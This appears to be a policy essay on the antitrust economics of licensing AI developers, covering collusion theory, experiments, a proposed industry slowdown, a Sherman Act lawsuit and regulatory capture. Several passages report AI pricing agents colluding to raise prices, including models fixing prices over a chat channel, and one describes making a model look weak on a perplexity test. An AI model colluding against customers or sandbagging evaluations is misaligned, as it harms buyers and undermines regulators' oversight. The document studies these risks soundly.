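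Collusion is also easier for firms that meet in several markets. Suppose two firms are alone in one market and face a third competitor in another. Collusion in the second market alone would require a discount factor of at least 0.67. The requirement falls to 0.60 if the two give the third firm a generous share of that market and deter each other from undercutting by threatening a price war in both markets. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already compete in cloud computing as well as AI. Part-ownership also makes collusion easier, because a firm gains less by taking customers from a company in which it holds shares, and both Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic. A licence would not create these ties, but regular meetings on standards would give the same companies another place to deal with each other.

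One impatient firm can make collusion fail. Suppose that two of three firms have a discount factor of 0.7. Each needs at least 30 percent of the market to keep to the agreed price, which leaves at most 40 percent for the third. If the third firm's discount factor is below 0.6, perhaps because it needs cash soon, even 40 percent is too little and it will cut its price. Economists call such a firm a maverick. A regulator might have good safety reasons to withdraw the licence of a company in such a hurry, but that company could also be the one keeping prices down.

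Large customers can make it harder for suppliers to collude by buying in bulk. The US government has bought vaccines this way so that suppliers compete for a few big contracts instead of many small ones. Bigger contracts give each supplier more reason to undercut its rivals, and the losers must wait longer to retaliate. Governments could buy AI services in the same way.

### What people do in experiments

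Economists test these ideas by putting people in charge of imaginary firms and paying them according to their profits. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001), Huck, Normann and Oechssler ran markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules, with each firm choosing how much to produce. Two firms colluded to some extent. Three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for competing firms. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and often produced more than that.

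Researchers took longer to establish a difference between three firms and four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier results with two new experiments involving 368 participants. Collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. The drop from three to four occurred whether or not the firms were alike.

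Two firms in an experimental market tend to collude if given enough time, but four apparently do not. Earlier researchers had found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* suggests that incentives explain the difference, since the number of firms had no direct effect once the experimenters held the incentive to collude constant. A licence that strengthened this incentive could therefore make four firms behave more like two.

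All these firms had to collude without talking to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested what happens when firms can talk. They had 168 students set whole-number prices from 0 to 100 for a product that cost nothing to make. There were 300 simulated buyers, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all of them. Each group first played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 periods in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

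| Firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

The formula for price-setting firms fits these results badly. From the 21st period on, each phase had a five-in-six chance of continuing after every period, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. According to the formula, up to six firms should then have been able to hold prices at 100. But prices stayed far below that in groups of four that could not talk, while groups of eight that could talk kept the average price above 50. The silent groups evidently struggled mainly to work out a common plan, and a minute of chat mostly solved that problem.

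Talking also had a lasting effect. In another set of four-firm markets, the students could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. If the same held among AI companies, a short period of legal coordination could affect their behaviour long after it ended. Students playing an hour-long game with no fear of prosecution are a poor stand-in, though, for executives advised by lawyers.

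The effect of communication on prices also depends on its content. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) found that hard information, which firms can verify, raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. Andres used machine learning to analyse such conversations and found that they raised prices only when firms were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. The effect disappeared if a firm expressly distanced itself from the conversation. Meetings of licence holders would therefore be safer if the firms exchanged test results but did not discuss release plans, and if an official attended to stop anyone who did.

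Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the European Commission's merger decisions and found that the Commission treats tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of similar size. Davies and Olczak (2008) found the same pattern in experiments, but a very different one among the cartels that authorities had prosecuted. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, suggest that this is because two firms can often keep prices up without talking, so they have less reason to risk an illegal cartel. In the price-setting experiment, groups of four firms gained most from talking. Three to six companies lead AI development, depending on how one counts, so permission to talk could make a large difference to them.

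An older model, which Reinhard Selten published in 1973 under a title that calls four firms few and six many, puts the dividing line higher. In his model, firms first decide whether to join a cartel, and the members then agree on binding production quotas. A firm that stays out benefits from the higher price without having to produce less. In a simplified version, with the same demand as in the earlier formula for quantity-setting firms, each member of a cartel of all *n* firms earns 1/(4*n*). A firm that leaves and adjusts its output to the others' quotas earns 1/16, so leaving pays only if there are more than four firms. Selten's number is higher than the experimental one largely because his cartel members cannot cheat. If a court or regulator enforced an agreement among four AI developers, they might well keep to it, even though four firms that cannot communicate almost never collude in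 laboratory experiments.

AI systems may collude more readily than people do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of AI agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, by an amount that varied with small changes in the instructions. A later version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues found that prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and only 3 percent with five. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one cut the two-agent figure to 10 percent. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets of four agents using inexpensive models. Agents based on Claude captured 79 percent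 of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, those based on Gemini 72 percent and those based on DeepSeek 24 percent, while GPT agents drifted to prices too high to be profitable. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion, although markets with one agent of each kind were less collusive than the average market with a single kind. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price each period, but moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to fix prices in a simulated auction. These were all simulations,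 but they suggest that four licensed companies could find it easier to collude if they left their pricing to AI agents.

### Price, safety, disclosure and speed

AI companies could restrain competition in price, safety spending, disclosure or how fast they develop new models. The conditions for restraint differ a good deal among the four.

Prices are the easiest for rivals to watch. Companies publish what they charge developers for using their models and can change it within a day, so a rival can quickly match a cut. Collusion would still be difficult at present, because large customers negotiate discounts in private, each new model changes what a dollar buys, and open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for all but the newest capabilities.

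Companies can hardly see what their rivals spend on safety, so a company that would spend more if its competitors did has no way to check whether they have. Harmful restraint is easier to sustain. Companies might all decline to adopt an expensive safeguard, each expecting that if it moved first, the others would follow and nobody would gain customers. Outside audits would make spending more visible, which could help companies maintain high standards together. But if rivals could read the results, each company could also learn how little it could get away with spending.

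The most likely form of collusion over disclosure is probably mutual silence. Hadshar and Davidson count on rivals to expose each other's misconduct, but a company that publicises a competitor's failed safety test invites the competitor to do the same. Accusations are public, so retaliation can come within days, and the accuser may gain few customers because some who leave its rival will go to a third company. Three firms could keep quiet for years without discussing it. Requiring companies to report incidents, and penalising them for omissions, would deal with this better than relying on competition.

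Colluding firms would find speed the hardest thing to restrain. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research and development very unlikely, because firms cannot easily monitor each other's research and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. If one firm stops holding back and uses a better model internally, it may be too far ahead to punish by the time the others find out. The theory of tacit collusion assumes that the punishing firms can still compete, which would be false if the lead were decisive.

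### An example with a decisive lead

Suppose, purely for illustration, that several firms are holding back the pace of development and share an industry profit of 1 per period, with a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that stops holding back takes the whole industry's profit for one period. With probability *q*, it then wins a decisive lead worth *W* = 10 in the next period. Otherwise, competition reduces every firm's profit to zero. At this discount factor, the entire industry's profit for ever is also worth 10, so the winner in effect becomes a permanent monopolist.

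A firm that keeps holding back expects 10/*n*, while one that stops holding back expects 1 + 0.9 × 10 × *q*, or 1 + 9*q*. Firms keep holding back as long as 10/*n* is at least 1 + 9*q*.

| Firms | Value of holding back | Highest *q* at which restraint lasts | Highest *q* with an expected penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
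| 6 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

If no lead were possible, up to ten firms could hold back together. A one-in-ten chance of a decisive lead lowers that limit to five. The size of the prize matters just as much. If the winner could also use its AI to take over other industries, raising *W* to 30, three firms would stop holding back once *q* passed about 0.09.

The last column assumes that a regulator punishes a firm for breaking ranks. A 50% chance of a fine worth twice the industry's profit in one period gives an expected penalty of 1, which gives the largest proportional help when there are six firms. Most fines are far smaller. If the industry earned $10 billion in a period, the $10 million maximum civil penalty in the July FRONTIER Act would be worth 0.001, too little to change any figure in the table. Withdrawing the firm's licence would be a much more serious threat because it could take away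 the prize, provided the government could still enforce its decision against the winner.

The example leaves out the possibility that racing causes a catastrophe. A firm that fears this for its own sake has a further reason to hold back, whatever its rivals do. The example also uses the same *q* for any number of firms. In a larger group, each firm would probably have less computing power and so a smaller chance of getting decisively ahead, which would make the difference between three firms and six smaller.

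### Useful and harmful restraint

The conditions that would help licensed developers slow down together would also help them collude to overcharge customers. In the example, three firms can tolerate a much higher chance of a decisive lead than six can. But going from six price-setting firms to three also lowers the discount factor needed for price collusion from 0.83 to 0.67, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Barriers to entry and a clear view of rivals' plans also make both a joint slowdown and price collusion easier.

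Slowing development would add to the risk of price collusion, because rapid innovation is one of the main things that now makes collusion difficult. A firm might also decide against cutting its prices for fear that the others would respond by speeding up development. Competition authorities would therefore need to watch prices more closely if the companies did slow down. The risk of collusion from a slowdown has received little attention in the 2026 dispute over whether to let the companies coordinate.

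A regulator can, to some extent, help companies check that their rivals are keeping to training limits without helping them collude on prices. Its inspectors could examine every training run and tell the other companies only whether each one had kept to the limit. Prices negotiated with large customers could stay secret, so that companies would find it hard to detect and punish a rival's discount.

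If the regulator sets and enforces the pace of development, as the SAFE AI draft would allow, the companies have less need to deter one another. The regulator could then license six or eight developers and get more competition on price, although it would need more inspectors. If the regulator is too weak to enforce a limit, restraint depends on the companies and works best with two or three of them. But with so few, they are also most likely to collude on price, and a weak regulator would probably struggle to stop them.

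## When agreeing to slow down becomes a cartel

In 2026 several leading AI companies began to discuss slowing down together. American competition law forbids most agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, even when their motives are good, so the discussion soon led to a lawsuit and a public quarrel with the government.

In an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could check that they had. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

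### The September proposal

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared a repeat of the attack by OpenAI's agents with more capable models. He did not want companies to stop training. He hoped to gain a year or two for research on keeping models under control, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
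2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step could amount to a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). With a waiver, officials would not have to take part. But the next day he told CBS that companies should discuss the pace of releases only with the government present, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

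Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly supported the essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies had started talking before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver, though their safety talks may not have covered the pace of development.

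### Suspicion in Washington

Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulations would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let companies already in the market stop competing. He was giving his personal opinion, but the administration took a similar view. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used that term for the request and that the companies had sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

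Ferguson's argument is strong against the combination he described, because companies with permission to talk can start colluding more easily, and barriers to entry help them keep doing it. His argument is weaker against a limit that applies only to the most capable models, because smaller companies could keep catching up. Anthropic says it prefers this kind of limit. Two weeks after Ferguson spoke, Trump and the companies signed their accord, and Ferguson is now a vice chair of the task force that deals with the companies.

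Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, distrust the exemption but offer a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Ordinary legal advice to trade associations suggests how companies can talk without an exemption. They keep to a written agenda with a lawyer in the room, take minutes, and exchange test results and incident reports but not prices, training schedules or release dates. Each company then decides alone how to use what it has learned. Talks like these could spread a good safeguard quickly but could not produce a joint slowdown, because no company would promise anything.

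### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

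The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, claims that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

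Lehane's confirmation probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it concerns actual contact between competitors. The other evidence is weaker. None of the quoted statements specifies how much anyone would slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A company can also let in evaluators without any promise from its rivals. The harm will be hard to measure because the defendants kept releasing better models that autumn, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

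Even a doubtful case can worry a company's lawyers. Suppose that 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for a year and a jury put their loss at 5 percent of what they paid. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. That is 36 times the maximum civil penalty in the July FRONTIER Act for defying an emergency safety order.

The case is probably still in its opening stage. Defendants who waive formal service get 60 days to respond, and a federal judge then often takes months to decide whether a complaint should go to trial.

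### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show an agreement. A company that slows down alone does not violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow and they do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territory, because the plaintiffs described similar behaviour but no facts that plausibly suggested an agreement. The Buist plaintiffs can point to more than similar behaviour, because the executives answered one another in public, but they still have to persuade a judge that the answers amounted to a commitment.

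The court then decides how strictly to judge the agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", mainly price-fixing and limits on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could easily treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because in form it is a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

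The companies could argue that a slowdown would limit the quality of their products more than the quantity, since they could sell as many subscriptions as before. They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its members cooperate. But the court still struck down the limits, and AI companies can sell models without cooperating.

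Regulators have also brought cases against companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements kept cleaner products from customers, whereas an AI slowdown would hold back products that might be dangerous. This difference is morally important, but a court might give it little weight.

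### Why a safety motive may not help

The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition serves the public, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

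Felstead sees a possible distinction in that the worst risks from AI fall largely on people who neither buy nor sell it, so customers who prefer a safer product cannot protect them by switching companies. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that began only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test stops work on that model and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The table compares his assessments of several versions of the scheme.

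| Arrangement | Why a developer would stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's test results trigger a pause | Intermediate |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | Their mutual promises | High |
| Congress requires a pause at a set threshold | The law | Very low |

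A private pause works best if companies make firm commitments, check each other and punish violations. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The common auditor does not fully solve this, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

### How government involvement changes the analysis

Official encouragement alone gives companies little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had knowingly gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval did not matter, because Congress had not given them the power to grant immunity. The September accord has no statutory force either, so Trump's signature would probably not protect the signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slower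 pace.

Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. AI companies can therefore campaign together for a mandatory limit that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

A binding government order changes the antitrust case most. If a statute required each developer to stop at a certain threshold, Felstead writes, compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. But the official who gives the order has to be independent of the industry. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a North Carolina dental board that had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but practising dentists controlled it through a majority of its seats, and no disinterested state official supervised the decision. A state that let licensed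 AI companies run their own licensing board could face the same problem.

### Lawful routes to cooperation

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to reduce companies' fear of antitrust liability. Most of these tools suit shared research or testing better than a slowdown.

| Route | What companies would get | What it would leave open |
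|---|---|---|
| A review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | Customers and state attorneys general can still sue |
| A registered joint research venture | Rule-of-reason treatment and single instead of triple damages | It does not protect a general promise to limit members' other research |
| A standards body | Similar protection for the body itself | The companies taking part do not share that protection |
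| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims, under government supervision | The president must find a possible threat to national defence |
| A new statute | An exemption, or an order to comply with a limit | Congress has to pass it |

A standards body could agree on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, and a regulator could later adopt the test. But companies can abuse such bodies. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's antitrust claim stand.

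The Defense Production Act comes closest to the waiver Amodei requested, with the government present at the companies' discussions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown, because an administration would have to argue that making less of something helps national defence.

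General guidance would be easier to issue. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and later opened an inquiry into replacing them. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety work. Guidance would tell companies how the agencies interpret the law but would not bind the courts. Approval from both agencies would also be less reassuring than it sounds because, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

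None of these routes would protect the companies abroad. Amodei asked for an American waiver, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one. The EU's main competition rule specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and may later have to defend that judgement in court.

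### Limits on what a model can do

By November the debate had shifted from whether companies could talk to each other to what they might limit. Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A delay that Anthropic chose alone is lawful, but the Buist plaintiffs may argue that this one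 carried out the alleged agreement.

Altman and Brockman asked frontier laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Under Amodei's outline, companies would obey a statute, but if the laboratories adopted OpenAI's limits by private agreement, they would be limiting the quality of competing products, which is close to what the Buist complaint alleges.

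Any limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested relying partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). If a model gives the pieces that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

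A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Evaluators can calculate perplexity with little computation for any model whose probabilities they can see, and it tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power.

Comparing models by perplexity can mislead, because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 10, while another gives the whole passage exactly the same probability but splits it into 1,300 pieces. The second model's perplexity is 10^(1000/1300), or about 5.9, although it predicts no better. Evaluators can fix this by measuring prediction per character, on text that none of the companies has trained on.

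Even a fair comparison would leave out much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity would probably lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at coding or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

A limit would also give companies a reason to cheat by making their models look weak on tests, whereas they normally want high scores. A developer could mix random guesses into a model's predictions during the test and remove the guesses afterwards. Giving the guesses half the weight would roughly double the perplexity. Evaluators would therefore need to test the model that the company actually uses, and would probably need to combine perplexity with tests of coding, hacking and AI research.

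Antitrust law would treat competitors' joint work on such a measure much more leniently than an agreement to set a limit based on it. Competitors often develop common tests, which help customers compare products. The legal risk grows when they agree on a maximum score.

### From a private agreement to a public rule

A licence could turn that private limit into a public rule. Congress would tell a regulator to set the limit, and each company would comply to keep its licence, without promising anything to a rival. The pacing power in the SAFE AI draft would work in much the same way, though the draft does not license companies. A regulator could also enforce the limit, whereas companies in an illegal agreement cannot sue a member for breaking it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's comparison with banking, arguing that supervisors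 inside a bank have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

But Congress could also give legal force to a cartel. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries wrote "codes of fair competition", and the president approved them. Companies that followed a code were exempt from antitrust law. The government approved more than 500 codes, many of which restricted prices or output, before the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, partly because Congress had given the president too little guidance about what the codes should contain. If Congress merely told an AI regulator to approve the industry's own limits, it could again authorize a cartel and give too little guidance.

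A public rule would be better than a private agreement if the regulator chose the limit from its own evidence and sometimes overruled the companies. The antitrust exemption should also be narrow, like the one in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which protects the exchange of technical warnings but expressly does not permit price-fixing. An AI law could protect compliance with the regulator's limit and leave antitrust law in force for prices, customers and any further restrictions the companies added themselves.

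Under such a law, customers could no longer sue the companies over a slowdown that the regulator had ordered. They and would-be competitors would need another way to object, such as a right to see the evidence and challenge the regulator in court. The order should also expire unless the regulator could show that it was still necessary.

The danger would also have to be real, because a slowdown delays useful products, including medical ones, whether companies or officials order it. Private cartels often collapse because their members cheat. A licence would make cheating much harder, so a mistaken limit could last longer as a public rule than as a private agreement.

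## Whether the regulator would serve the firms it licenses

A regulator that could block a model or limit the pace of development would control billions of dollars of its licensees' revenue. The companies would have a strong incentive to influence it, and they would know more about the technology than most of the people it could hire.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He thought an industry could use government power, above all to keep out newcomers, and gave occupational licensing as an example. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler's famous line claims too much. Moss and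 Carpenter report that newer research finds capture to be a matter of degree.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that causes a policy harmful to the public interest. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good rule is not capture. A rule can also favour large companies without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where the cost of proving that a medicine works is much easier for large, established companies to bear than for small ones.

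*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models with three levels: politicians, an agency and a firm. The agency learns something about the firm that the politicians cannot see, and the firm may reward officials for keeping quiet. In a simple version, hiding the fact is worth *G* to the firm, and each dollar's worth of favours costs it *k* dollars, where *k* is more than 1 because the firm has to disguise the favours and risks prosecution. The firm can offer favours worth up to *G*/*k*. Politicians can prevent the deal by paying officials at least that much for reporting the fact.

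For AI, that reward would be too large to pay. If a failed safety test would cost a company $300 million in delayed sales and *k* is 10, the company could offer favours worth $30 million, and no civil service pays bonuses of that size. Politicians would instead have to make favours riskier, or have several people who don't answer to each other see every test result.

### Four routes to influence

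Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most. Setting the agenda came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in nine and the status of technology executives in seven. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The sample was small and not random, and the United States had no AI licensing law, so the study cannot show how companies would treat a regulator that controlled their revenue.

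Lobbying is the easiest route of industry influence to measure. Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. The companies' federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024. These are small sums for such companies, and the disclosures leave out donations to political groups, which can be far larger.

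The promise of a job can influence an official who would never take a bribe. In De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a firm may prefer to reward friendly regulators with well-paid jobs because everyone can see that it delivers the reward. The firm and the official need not discuss the arrangement. Officials notice who gets hired, and an industry norm develops that ordinary anti-corruption rules don't cover. Evidence on how much this matters is limited. Chicago Booth notes that critics of the revolving door between regulators and industry have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to measure its effects.

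Hiring people from industry can help a regulator. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. Few people without experience at a leading developer could have done that job. A rule against hiring anyone with industry experience would leave the regulator more dependent on what companies told it.

The third way the regulator could come to serve the firms is by depending on them for information and technical expertise. A company chooses what to disclose, and OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company can also turn a dispute into a technical one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that arguing with companies about their own statistics feels like "you're just losing". The regulator may also have to borrow the developers' tests, since they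 invented many of the tests in use.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. They used a language model to extract citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

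This is good evidence that companies do not dominate the written record, but it covers only one channel of influence. A company can also give the regulator unpublished test results without citing anything, or meet with it privately without filing a comment that would be counted.

Influence that works through shared assumptions is the hardest kind to detect. Officials who attend the same events as executives, read the same research and admire the same engineers may come to see a problem as the companies do. One person whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another recalled asking a circle of academics who were all very critical of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to DeepMind. A large share had. No interviewee said regulators already identified with the AI industry. Many doubted that any specific rule could prevent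 this kind of influence.

### Why a few firms organise more easily

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most laws written for particular technologies, partly because he expects the largest companies to shape them. He draws on Mancur Olson's theory that a small group with a lot at stake will organise better than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a weak rule is worth $1 billion to four equal companies and costs 250 million people $4 each. Hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $4, but each company gains $250 million, so it would pay for a $100 million campaign by itself. If 1,000 equal companies shared the same gain, each would get $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

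A licensed oligopoly would therefore be unusually good at lobbying for anything its members all want. But those members often want different things, and each has the expertise to tell a regulator when another is wrong. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. The governor signed the bill that September. In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, and Anthropic opposed it.

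They also fund opposing political groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state rules and has raised more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

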